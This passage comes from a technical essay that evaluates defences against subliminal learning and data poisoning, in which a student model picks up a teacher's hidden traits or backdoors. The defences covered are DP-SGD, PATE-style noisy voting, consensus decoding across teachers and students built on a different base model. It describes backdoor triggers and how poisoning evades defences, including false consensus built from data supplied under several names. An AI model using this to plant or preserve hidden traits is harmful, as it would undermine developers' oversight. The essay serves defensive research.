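The lessons about testing carry over better. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences without a privacy guarantee, two of them based on distillation. Adapting the attacks to each defence and concentrating on the most exposed records revealed about ten times as much leakage as standard tests. A carefully tuned version of DP-SGD outperformed all five defences, even though its noise was too weak to give a meaningful guarantee.

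Averages had hidden much of the problem. In an undefended image classifier, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Averaging over many animals could hide the same problem with traits, because a defence could greatly lower the average preference while the preference for one animal, or sycophancy, still transferred.

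Privacy research also supports comparing a defended model with one whose training stopped early. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* made this comparison for adversarial regularization, which penalizes a model during training if a second model can guess membership from its scores. On purchase records, attack accuracy was 59.5% against the defended model and 59.2% against an undefended model stopped at about the same test accuracy, so the defence protected no better than early stopping.

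For hidden traits, the equivalent of testing a defence against a stronger observer is training the student under the conditions that most favour transfer. If the threat is a deliberate attack, someone who knows the defence should produce the training data. A noise or truncation defence that has been tested only on a student with default settings, much like MemGuard in 2019, has yet to be tested under harder conditions.

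## Training the student with differential privacy

Unlike MemGuard, differential privacy has a proven guarantee against every possible attack. This appeals to developers who worry about inherited traits but don't know which ones to look for. However, the guarantee only limits the influence of any single training record, and a biased teacher may have generated all of them.

The definition compares two runs of the same randomized training procedure M. One run uses a dataset D, and the other uses D′, which differs from D in one record. In the standard form, which Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, use, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if every such pair and every set S of possible results obey

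$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

S can be any set of trained models, such as all students that name the owl in more than half of their answers. A smaller privacy budget ε gives a stricter guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure, normally well below one divided by the number of records. For example, if ε is 1, δ is zero and the student has a 1% chance of becoming an owl lover without a certain record, adding that record can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. No later use or modification of the finished student can weaken the guarantee unless it draws on the training data again.

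The developer decides what counts as a record. In the owl experiments, the natural choice is one list of numbers together with its prompt.

### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to satisfy the definition is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its main steps.

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute the gradient separately for each one. (Ordinary training needs only their average.)
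2. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the average and use the result to update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop when the budget is spent.

If $g_i$ is the gradient for record i, B is the expected batch size and σ sets the amount of noise, the update uses

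$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

If the clipping threshold C is 1, three records with gradients of length 0.5, 2 and 10 have their gradients clipped to lengths 0.5, 1 and 1. No record can then change the sum of the gradients by more than 1, and adding noise of about that size to every weight makes the change hard to detect. The threshold needs careful tuning. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that a low threshold cuts off useful signal, while a high one adds more noise because the noise is proportional to C.

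Privacy accounting starts from a single step. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the usual analysis as a game in which an adversary knows both candidate datasets and all the settings, sees one update, and has to work out which dataset produced it. The simplest way to combine steps is to add up their ε values, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 10. Better methods give much smaller totals, partly because any one record is left out of most of the random batches. Google used such a method for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a total of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens after 100,000 steps.

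Noise is a bigger problem for large models. Every weight gets noise of the same scale, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000, the noise on 10 million weights has a length of about 3.2, while the average clipped gradient can't be longer than 1. Most of each update is then noise. The student learns only because the noise points in a new direction at every step while the useful part of the gradient stays fairly consistent.

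### When the biased teacher wrote every record

The guarantee for one record extends to many by changing them one at a time. Let $D_0$ be a dataset with k records from a biased teacher, and replace those records one by one with records from a neutral teacher to get $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on up to $D_k$. If δ is zero, which is called pure differential privacy, applying the definition k times gives

$$P[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon} P[M(D_2) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} P[M(D_k) \in S]$$

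This is group privacy: a budget of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. (With a nonzero δ, the allowance for failure grows as well.)

With ε = 1, one bad record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the biased teacher wrote all 10,000 records, as in the owl experiments, the factor is $e^{10{,}000}$, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out. For an outcome that would otherwise have a 1% chance, five bad records are enough to push the bound above 1.

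The simple bound is looser than it needs to be for DP-SGD. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that when the noise is large relative to the share of records in each batch, a DP-SGD step behaves much like adding Gaussian noise to the whole dataset's contribution. Telling two datasets apart then amounts to telling apart two bell curves. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the centres of the curves are about 0.27 standard deviations apart for one changed record, and k times as far apart for k records. An outcome that had a 1% chance can then rise to at most

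$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.01) + 0.27\,k\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the two calculations.

| Records from the biased teacher | Highest possible chance, simple bound | Highest possible chance, bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 5 | No limit | 16% |
| 10 | No limit | 64% |
| 20 | No limit | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | No limit | No limit |

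The sharper calculation helps when a few records are bad, but not when a teacher wrote a hundred bad records, let alone the whole dataset.

A developer could try to make the budget small enough to cover all 10,000 records. Holding the factor to 2 requires $e^{10{,}000\,\varepsilon} = 2$, so ε would have to be about 0.00007. But the same limit applies if S is the set of students that solve at least half of the problems in an algebra test. A student with a 1% chance of doing that without the teacher's lessons would have at most a 2% chance after training on all of them. The definition doesn't distinguish between wanted and unwanted influence, so any budget that provably stops the trait from transferring also provably stops the student from learning algebra from the teacher.

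Repeated text causes the same problem on a smaller scale. VaultGemma's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under its privacy guarantee. For seven copies, ε rises from 2 to 14 under the simple bound, which corresponds to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, make a related objection to defences that assume a limited number of bad examples. An untrustworthy source can corrupt everything it supplies, so a budget counted in examples does not describe the threat. (A developer with several teachers can instead treat each whole teacher as the unit to protect against.)

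### Patterns across the whole dataset

Differential privacy is designed to let dataset-wide patterns through, so that people can study a population without exposing anyone in it. A private method that hid every pattern would be useless for that purpose.

The five-token example shows how easily a trait can pass as such a pattern. Among 100,000 numbers, the neutral teacher would write 906 about 2,500 times and the owl teacher about 5,000 times. Suppose someone publishes only the count of 906s, with enough noise to satisfy pure differential privacy at ε = 1. Each record is a list of at most ten numbers, so adding or removing one can change the count by at most ten, and noise with a typical size of ten is enough. A reader of the noisy count could not tell whether any particular list was in the data, but could tell the two teachers apart with near certainty, because the gap of 2,500 is about 250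 times the size of the noise.

Distribution inference, also called property inference, exploits the same weakness. For example, a noisy count of the women in a large dataset would reveal their proportion almost exactly. A student that learns a teacher's favourite numbers is learning a property of the dataset in much the same way, although DP-SGD gives the student noisy gradients rather than a simple count.

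Experiments with language models suggest that DP-SGD also keeps models from learning some information that appears in more than one record. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, varied how often facts appeared in the training data. A fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. Under stricter privacy budgets, models did not learn the facts even at the highest frequencies tested. A trait recurs far more often, since it can influence every record the teacher writes, but it is much fainter in each record than a plainly stated fact. These results therefore don't settle whether a privately trained student would learn a trait.

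### Evidence from data poisoning

Researchers have tested differential privacy more directly against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), whose work Razmi and colleagues summarize, proved a limit on what such an attacker can achieve. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, for instance the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If J can't be negative and the attacker controls k records, then

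$$J(\text{poisoned data}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\,J(\text{clean data})$$

With ε = 1 and a cost of 100 on clean data, one poisoned record cannot lower the cost below 37, but with five the bound drops to 0.7. The bound relies on group privacy, so it fails in the same way as k grows. Razmi and colleagues also call the bound loose and point out that Ma and colleagues did not test it on deep networks or practical attacks.

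Hong and colleagues (2020) expected DP-SGD to help for a different reason. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping would shrink the long gradients, and noise would obscure what remained. Razmi and colleagues report that this gave some protection against certain attacks but worked poorly against backdoors, where the attacker trains the model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. The approach seems even less suited to subliminal learning, because if one teacher wrote all the data, there is no clean majority for the teacher's gradients to stand out from.

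Jagielski and Oprea (2021) argued that differential privacy itself is not a defence against poisoning. They suggested that when DP-SGD does help, the benefit may come from settings other than the noise.

Razmi and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement. They pasted a small patch into the corner of images from one class and relabelled those images as another class, so that the model would learn to misclassify any image with the patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, they poisoned half of one class, or 5% of the whole dataset. An undefended model classified 91.2% of clean test images correctly, and the patch caused the intended misclassification 98.1% of the time.

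They then looked for the loosest privacy budget that would hold the attack's success to 1% or less. With a tenth of one class poisoned, about 1% of the dataset, DP-SGD met that limit at ε = 2 and still classified 88.7% of clean images correctly, a loss of only about 2.5 percentage points. Their starting point was easy, since they used a network already trained on other images and retrained only its final layers.

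The guarantee cannot explain this success, because about 500 poisoned images at ε = 2 give a factor of $e^{1{,}000}$, which rules out nothing. DP-SGD evidently protected the model in a way the proof does not cover. The amount of protection depended on the optimizer, the learning rate and the clipping threshold as well as the noise, and the best defence overall was an ensemble of models with its privacy noise switched off. Both results support part of Jagielski and Oprea's argument.

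This is the most encouraging evidence for using DP-SGD against inherited traits, but it comes from a test in which 99% of the images were clean, including thousands from the attacked class with correct labels. Noise can hide a pattern in 1% of the data while leaving a pattern in the other 99% visible. A student with a single biased teacher has no clean majority in its training data. When Razmi and colleagues increased the poisoned share at a fixed ε of 1, the backdoor became more successful.

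However, the attack's success followed a different pattern in runs that combined a low learning rate, heavy noise and a small clipping threshold. Razmi and colleagues speculate that a model trained this way hardly learns what ordinary images look like but retains the repetitive trigger. If so, too much privacy noise could leave a student learning little beyond the most repetitive feature of its data, which might be a trait that runs through everything the teacher writes.

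The 2026 work on provable robustness trains many models with DP-SGD and takes a majority vote on each prediction. It then uses the models' privacy guarantees to calculate how many training records an attacker could add or remove before the majority might change. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, the resulting robustness guarantees were stronger than those from an earlier analysis, which also did not fully account for how a group of records gains influence as it grows.

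Suppose 99% of private training runs on clean data produce a student without the trait. By the rough bell-curve estimate, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, most runs would still do so after an attacker changed up to eight records. Such a certificate might help against someone who slips a few poisoned examples into a large dataset, but it would not help a developer whose teacher wrote the dataset. Certifying a result also requires training many students instead of one.

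### Could the noise still hurt the trait more than the task?

No published experiment seems to have trained a student with DP-SGD on a biased teacher's outputs and measured the trait. Lu and colleagues combined distillation with differential privacy, but they measured membership inference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* compares a penalty on early drift with paraphrasing and with freezing some of the student's layers, but not with differential privacy. The rest of this discussion is therefore conjecture.

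The backdoor results show that DP-SGD can protect a model even when its formal privacy guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. It might also block trait transfer if a trait's signal is much weaker than the intended task's, because the right amount of noise could then mask the trait while still letting the student learn the task. A rough calculation shows when this could happen.

Let a be the average amount by which a record's clipped gradient points toward the trait. After T steps with learning rate η, the trait has moved the student by ηTa in that direction. The noise at each step has a standard deviation of σC/B and its direction is random, so in total it moves the student by about $\eta\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C/B$. To keep the same privacy budget over more steps, the developer has to raise σ. In the bell-curve approximation, $\sigma = B\sqrt{T}/(N\mu)$, where N is the number of records and μ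 is the distance between the curves for one record. The ratio of signal to noise is then

$$\frac{\eta\,T\,a}{\eta\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C/B} = \frac{N \mu\, a}{C}$$

The number of steps cancels out, so the formula depends only on the number of records, the privacy budget and the signal's strength relative to the clipping threshold. The table shows the formula's results at ε = 1 (μ = 0.27) for a hypothetical task signal of 5% of the threshold and a hypothetical trait signal of 0.1% of it.

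| Records | Task: signal-to-noise ratio | Trait: signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 135 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1,350 | 27 |

With 1,000 records, the student could learn the task while the noise hid the trait. With 10,000, the size of the datasets in the owl experiments, the trait would start to show. There may therefore be a range in which private training removes a weak trait with only a modest loss in task performance, but the developer would have to know how weak the trait is to find it. More data would also offset this noise faster than it offsets noise on the teacher's outputs. Doubling the number of records makes up for halving μ, which roughly corresponds to halving ε, whereas a student needs four times as much data to make up for twice the noise on the outputs.

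The calculation assumes a constant gradient and covers only one direction. In a real student, noise on millions of other weights would reduce performance on the task too. The calculation also ignores that the data may reveal some parts of a trait much more clearly than others.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied this unevenness. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each teacher a known steering vector, such as one for cats. The student had to recover the vector from number lists. When it trained on the teacher's full probabilities, it recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists. When it trained on the sampled numbers, its vector was still well short of the teacher's after tens of thousands of lists.

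Their explanation is that some parts of the vector strongly affect which numbers the teacher writes, while others barely do. Students learn the parts with strong effects first. The parts with weak effects take many more updates to learn, during which the student also fits the random errors in its particular sample of numbers. In one test with 500 lists, the error in the student's vector reached its minimum after 100 updates and then rose. With 8,000 lists, it kept falling for 880 updates.

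DP-SGD's noise could make this worse for the student. Under Chen and colleagues' approximation, sampling errors are smaller in the faint directions than in the visible ones, whereas privacy noise is equally large in every direction. A direction ten times fainter therefore has a ten times weaker early training signal but the same privacy noise. If traits lie mostly in faint directions and useful skills in visible ones, private training would weaken traits more than skills. Chen and colleagues' students had no useful skill to learn, so their results can't show whether skills and traits divide this way. How much sampling errors matter also seems to depend on the setting, since Madl found that students trained on one sampled token per position picked up about as much of a trait as those trained on full probabilities.

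Clipping is less likely to discriminate between the trait and the task, because it multiplies a record's whole gradient by one number and so shrinks both parts equally. But a few weights with very large gradients could use up most of the clipping threshold and leave the trait's part below the noise. Blank and colleagues blamed such weights for the failure of plain gradient descent to transfer traits. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent, and so did Nief and colleagues, who found the transfer about as strong as with the AdamW or Muon optimizers. So large gradients on a few weights don't reliably block a trait.

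Ordinary gradient clipping isn't enough to prevent trait transfer. Hadley and Gultepe limited the length of the gradient to 1.0 in their training runs, and animal preferences still transferred. Ordinary clipping shortens the combined gradient of a whole batch and adds no noise, while DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately and adds noise.

The amount of training data can also affect whether a trait transfers. Feng's *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) found that students with low-rank LoRA add-ons could acquire a preference for cats from 10,000 examples, while higher ranks and full fine-tuning needed more. Developers who train with differential privacy usually want as much data as possible, because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. If the estimate above is right, a larger dataset would help the student learn the hidden trait as well as the task despite that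 noise.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma shows most clearly the drawbacks of training a language model with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on 2,048 specialized chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The table compares VaultGemma with Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

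| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

*VaultGemma* describes the private model as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 probably comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 dataset and training recipe rather than from differential privacy. Google prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the continuation, whereas every non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

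Most developers would start from an existing model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on 355 Wikipedia articles about science and AI that were not in its original training data, mixed with 20,000 randomly chosen articles. They then asked it to write articles on the same science and AI topics. The scores are the percentage of claims in the model's articles that an automated fact-checker judged correct.

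| Training | AI topics: score | AI topics: share of gain kept | Science topics: score | Science topics: share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 0% | 52.1 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 100% | 56.1 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 19% | 53.6 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | −27% | 53.5 | 35% |

The percentages of the gain are imprecise because the gains are only four or five points. Still, private training lost well over half of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on both sets of topics. It did not noticeably harm what GPT-J already knew, so the loss was in new material, which is what a developer wants the student to learn in distillation. These budgets are also far too loose to give any guarantee about a teacher's trait. A budget of 8 is more than 100,000 times the 0.00007 needed to cover 10,000 records.

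A developer who checked only perplexity could miss the damage done by private training. Ramesh and colleagues found that the private model often predicted the articles better than the non-private one did, but got fewer facts right when it wrote articles itself. They also found that private training flattens a model's output probabilities, which makes wrong answers more likely. Anyone testing DP-SGD as a defence against traits should therefore measure task performance directly. Flatter probabilities could also lower the share of answers that name the owl without removing the underlying preference, so the control student needs private training too.

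How much performance a student loses to private training depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD* (2026) lists seven private methods at ε = 1. The best scored 99.06%, almost the same as the 99.10% of ordinary training, and the worst scored 95.91%. In Lu and colleagues' distillation experiments, private students kept a third of the gain in mathematics but almost none in medicine. Private training reduces performance little when the dataset is large and the task is simple. Distilling a capable language model is usually a large and complex task, and the hardest skills to learn are likely to suffer first.

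Much of the research on reducing the performance lost to private training tries to put noise on fewer weights. LoRA does this by training only a small add-on. Zheng and colleagues narrow the training further. They record how the weights move during a short private training run, find the few directions that account for most of the movement, and then train only along those directions, adding noise only there. They report results close to those of non-private training. This method could discard a trait that lies outside the main directions, or it could protect one that lies along them from most of the noise. The second possibility is a real concern because Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in a low-rank add-on can carry most of an animal preference. The forms of private training that reduce performance least may therefore be the ones in which traits transfer most easily.

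## Combining several teachers so that no one teacher decides

Limiting each record's influence does little when a biased teacher wrote every record. A developer with several teachers can instead limit each teacher's influence. A skill that most teachers share can still reach the student, while a trait that only one has should mostly disappear.

### Noisy voting

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. They designed it to protect sensitive records, such as medical histories, not to block trait transfer.

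1. Split the private data into n parts that don't overlap, and train one teacher on each part.
2. Show all the teachers the same public, unlabelled input, and count the votes $n_j$ for each possible label j.
3. Add random noise to every count.
4. Release only the label with the highest noisy count.
5. Train the student on the public inputs and the released labels.

The released label is

$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \right\}$$

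where Lap(1/γ) is noise from the Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/γ. Replacing one teacher moves one vote, so one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. Each released label therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ. The proof assumes that changing a single record could change its teacher in any way at all, so the guarantee already covers a teacher whose data was entirely bad.

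### Ten teachers, one of which prefers owls

Suppose ten teachers vote on the next number in a list, and one of them prefers owls. If the preference doesn't change that teacher's first choice, the vote removes the trait completely. The trait can affect the vote only at divergence tokens, where the owl teacher's first choice differs from a neutral teacher's (for example, 906 instead of 412).

If the other nine all choose 412, it wins by 9 votes to 1, and without noise the owl teacher has no effect. With noise, 906 can still win. For two candidates, Papernot and colleagues' formula gives the chance of this as

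$$\frac{2 + \gamma g}{4\,e^{\gamma g}}$$

where g is 412's lead. The table uses γ = 0.5, which means noise with an average size of two votes and ε = 1 for each token.

| Votes of the other nine (412 to 906) | Chance of 906 if the tenth teacher is neutral | Chance of 906 if the tenth teacher prefers owls |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 7 to 2 | 6.2% | 13.5% |
| 5 to 4 | 28% | 50% |
| 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 98.8% |

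A developer who wants to stop trait transfer and doesn't need privacy could leave the noise out. The owl teacher would then have no effect in the first two rows, but it would still turn a 6–4 win for 412 into a tie in the third. Such close votes may be common at divergence tokens, because teachers trained on different data will sometimes disagree there for reasons unrelated to the trait. One biased vote therefore has the most influence at the positions that carry the trait.

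In the last row, all the teachers descend from a model that already preferred owls. The guarantee still holds, but it gives no protection here because it only limits the effect of replacing one teacher, and the other nine still vote for 906.

The privacy guarantee also weakens as votes accumulate. Papernot and colleagues trained a student to read handwritten digits with only 100 labels from 250 teachers, for a total ε of 2.04. Text needs a vote for every token, and the owl datasets contained up to 100,000 numbers. With the same noise and that many votes, the simpler of Papernot and colleagues' two formulas gives a total ε of about 1,150, a guarantee too weak to rule anything out. Reducing ε to 1 would take noise of about 3,200 votes on each count, which would require many thousands of teachers. The other formula gives a lower total when the teachers agree overwhelmingly, but such agreement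 is least likely at divergence tokens.

### How independent are the teachers?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These results make it risky to count ten good models as ten independent votes, although they concern wrong answers to exam questions rather than hidden traits.

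Using several teachers doesn't always involve a vote. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites several reports on frontier models whose developers distilled a group of specialists into one student. According to *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), this method sends each query to the teacher for its subject. The developers of *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists this way. The coding specialist alone guides the student on every coding example, so if it has a hidden trait, the other six can't outvote it.

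### Mixing data from two teachers

Schrodi and colleagues tried a simpler method than voting. They trained students on a mixture of data from two teachers with the same hidden preference, one a Qwen model and the other a Gemma model. This typically weakened the transfer of the preference. Their poster gives this result only in words, and "typically" implies exceptions.

Outvoting can't explain the result, because the teachers had the same preference. A likelier explanation is that the signal is specific to each model, so the Gemma teacher's lists are mostly noise to a student built on Qwen. If so, mixing might only dilute the data that transfers the preference.

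Dilution alone weakens transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced part of a biased Qwen teacher's 10,000 number lists with random numbers or with an unbiased teacher's numbers. The more biased lists remained, the stronger the student's preference became. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer also grows with the number of different examples from a biased teacher, and that repeating a small dataset doesn't have the same effect. Mixing two teachers in a dataset of fixed size halves the number of examples from each. A developer who then doubled the dataset might bring the trait back. The missing test would compare a mixture of two teachers with the same number of lists from one of them alone.

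Whether a trait transfers also depends on the student's training settings. In the *Verbalizing* experiments, two Llama students hardly changed after ordinary training on biased lists, yet the researchers could recover the teacher's hidden instruction from those lists. Adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or training only its input embeddings, brought the trait out. A mixture that looks safe under one training recipe may still contain the trait.

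### Keeping only what the teachers agree on

With soft labels, the obvious way to combine teachers is to average their probabilities. In the earlier five-token example, the neutral teacher gives the token 906 a probability of 2.5% and the owl teacher gives it 5.0%, so the average is 3.75% and half of the trait's effect remains. With nine neutral teachers and one owl teacher, a tenth remains. But by the same reasoning as for output noise, a signal a tenth as strong takes only a hundred times as much data to detect.

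Narang and colleagues proposed instead taking the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, then rescaling the results to add up to one. In the example this gives 906 a probability of 2.6%, almost the neutral teacher's figure. Their second rule compares each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers raised a token's probability, or all lowered it, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability.

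This approach trains one teacher on each source of data, uses a rule that combines the teachers to write new answers to the training prompts, and trains a fresh copy of the base model on those answers. In one test, both teachers learned to end every answer with a joke. One also learned a hidden preference for pandas from number lists, and the other a preference for eagles. The second rule produced text with the joke ending 88.3% of the time, while the combined share of panda and eagle answers was only 1.56 percentage points above the base model's. The student trained on this text kept the ending in 86.2% of answers, and its panda and eagle share was 0.55 points above the base model's.

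The remaining preference could be larger than that. Narang and colleagues asked a Qwen student to name its favourite animal in a short answer. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer such questions with "Qwen" but still mention the teacher's animal in everyday conversation, so direct questions alone can miss most of the transfer.

A second test used a more useful skill and a more serious fault. Four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and one, two or three of them also trained on bad medical advice. The table shows the percentage of bad answers among 80 replies to medical questions. The base model scored 1%, and teachers trained on bad advice scored 49% to 58%.

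| Bad teachers out of four | Train on all the data together | Average the teachers' weight changes | Minimum | Minimum change from base | Agreement of any three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| 3 | 43% | 36% | 16% | 4% | 45% |

All five methods classified between 85% and 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, so the protection barely reduced accuracy on this task. The rule based on changes from the base model did best overall because a single good teacher was enough to block the bad advice. This rule also needs a good base model, since it falls back on the base model's behaviour, including any traits already there.

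These teachers were less varied than a real group would be. The bad ones all trained on the same data with different random seeds, and so did the good ones. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether independently collected datasets differ enough for the method to work. They also haven't tested the method against an attacker who knows the rule. Someone who supplies data under several names could create a false consensus.

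*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* points out that consensus decoding stops a trait from being expressed but does not stop a model from learning it from any one dataset. This is true of the teachers, which keep their traits in their weights and would show them if used alone. The fresh student never receives those weights, but it can still learn any trait that the combined text carries. In a harder test, with five bad medical teachers and one good one, the combined teachers gave 5 bad answers out of 320 and the student gave 12. The models and the judge had changed slightly between the two measurements, so training the student may not account for the whole difference.

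### Generating private text

Privacy researchers use a similar way of combining predictions to write synthetic documents. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model receives many prompts, each containing a different private record, and computes the next token's logits for each prompt. The procedure clips every logit to a fixed range, adds up the results and samples a token, and the randomness of sampling takes the place of added noise.

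Generating text this way used to yield fewer than ten documents at a reasonable level of privacy. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, produced thousands, partly by using none of the privacy budget on tokens that a model could predict without the private records. *InvisibleInk* (2025) notes that each token can still require many model calls, and that clipping too tightly makes unlikely tokens more probable and ruins the text.

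The procedure has a more basic problem as a defence against traits, because the same model answers every prompt and a trait in that model affects all the predictions equally. Limiting a teacher's influence would take a separate teacher for each prompt. If the procedure clips the logits of ten teachers to between −10 and 10 and then averages them, one hostile teacher can still shift the average by up to 2, almost three times the 0.7 shift that expressed the love of owls in the five-token example.

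### Costs of using several teachers

Splitting the data makes each teacher worse. In Papernot and colleagues' digit experiment, a model trained on all the data scored 99.2%, while the 250 teachers averaged 83.9%. Their noisy vote scored 93.2%, and the student recovered most of the remaining loss, reaching 98.0% with the help of thousands of unlabelled images. But digits are an easy case, because there are only ten possible labels and plenty of examples of each. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a 250th of its data may contain nothing about a rare subject.

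Even well-trained teachers lose rare knowledge when they vote, because voting can't distinguish a fact that only one teacher knows from a trait that only one teacher has. When Narang and colleagues removed the joke ending from one of four teachers' data, the minimum rule produced it in none of 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree brought it back in 104. But the same relaxed rule let through bad medical advice that three teachers shared, so the developer has to guess in advance how many teachers will share a fault. Differences in wording cause a similar loss. When one teacher introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128 endings, and an extra step that matched phrases by meaning raised this to 111. In the Colombian law test, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote scored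 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Consensus decoding must run every teacher at every token, but only while generating the training data. It also needs the teachers' next-token probabilities, and each teacher must be able to continue text it didn't write. Narang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an old model whose interface shows the five most likely tokens. The minimum rule often could not choose a token because the teachers' short lists had none in common. A company that trains its own teachers can see all of their probabilities, but it probably builds them from one base model, and a vote can't remove a trait they all inherited from that model.

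## Students built on a different base model

A developer who can't remove a trait from the teachers can still choose the student's base model. If the trait depends on quirks of one base model's weights, a student built on a different base should learn the intended task without the trait.

The first experiments supported this idea. In tests by Cloud and colleagues, number lists mostly failed to pass on animal preferences between different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share a checkpoint. The researchers wrote in their summary that the effect "only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model". Their theorem, which assumes shared starting weights, offered an explanation.

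A different base therefore looked like a complete defence. It requires no knowledge of the trait, there is no noise level or privacy budget to tune, and the training data stays untouched. But the theorem doesn't rule out transfer without a shared initialization, and the experiments were small. Some pairs of models had as few as five runs, each with a different animal, enough to rule out a large effect but not a weak or occasional one.

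Blank and colleagues tested transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in both directions, using three animals, and concluded that cross-model transfer does not occur.

| Animal | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

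This is good evidence against a strong effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because the comparison is with an untrained model instead of a matched control. The preference for tigers fell in both directions, and that drop could hide a slight push toward them. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between base models through numbers, and Schrodi and colleagues had earlier seen a few modest cases.

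### Changing one part of pretraining at a time

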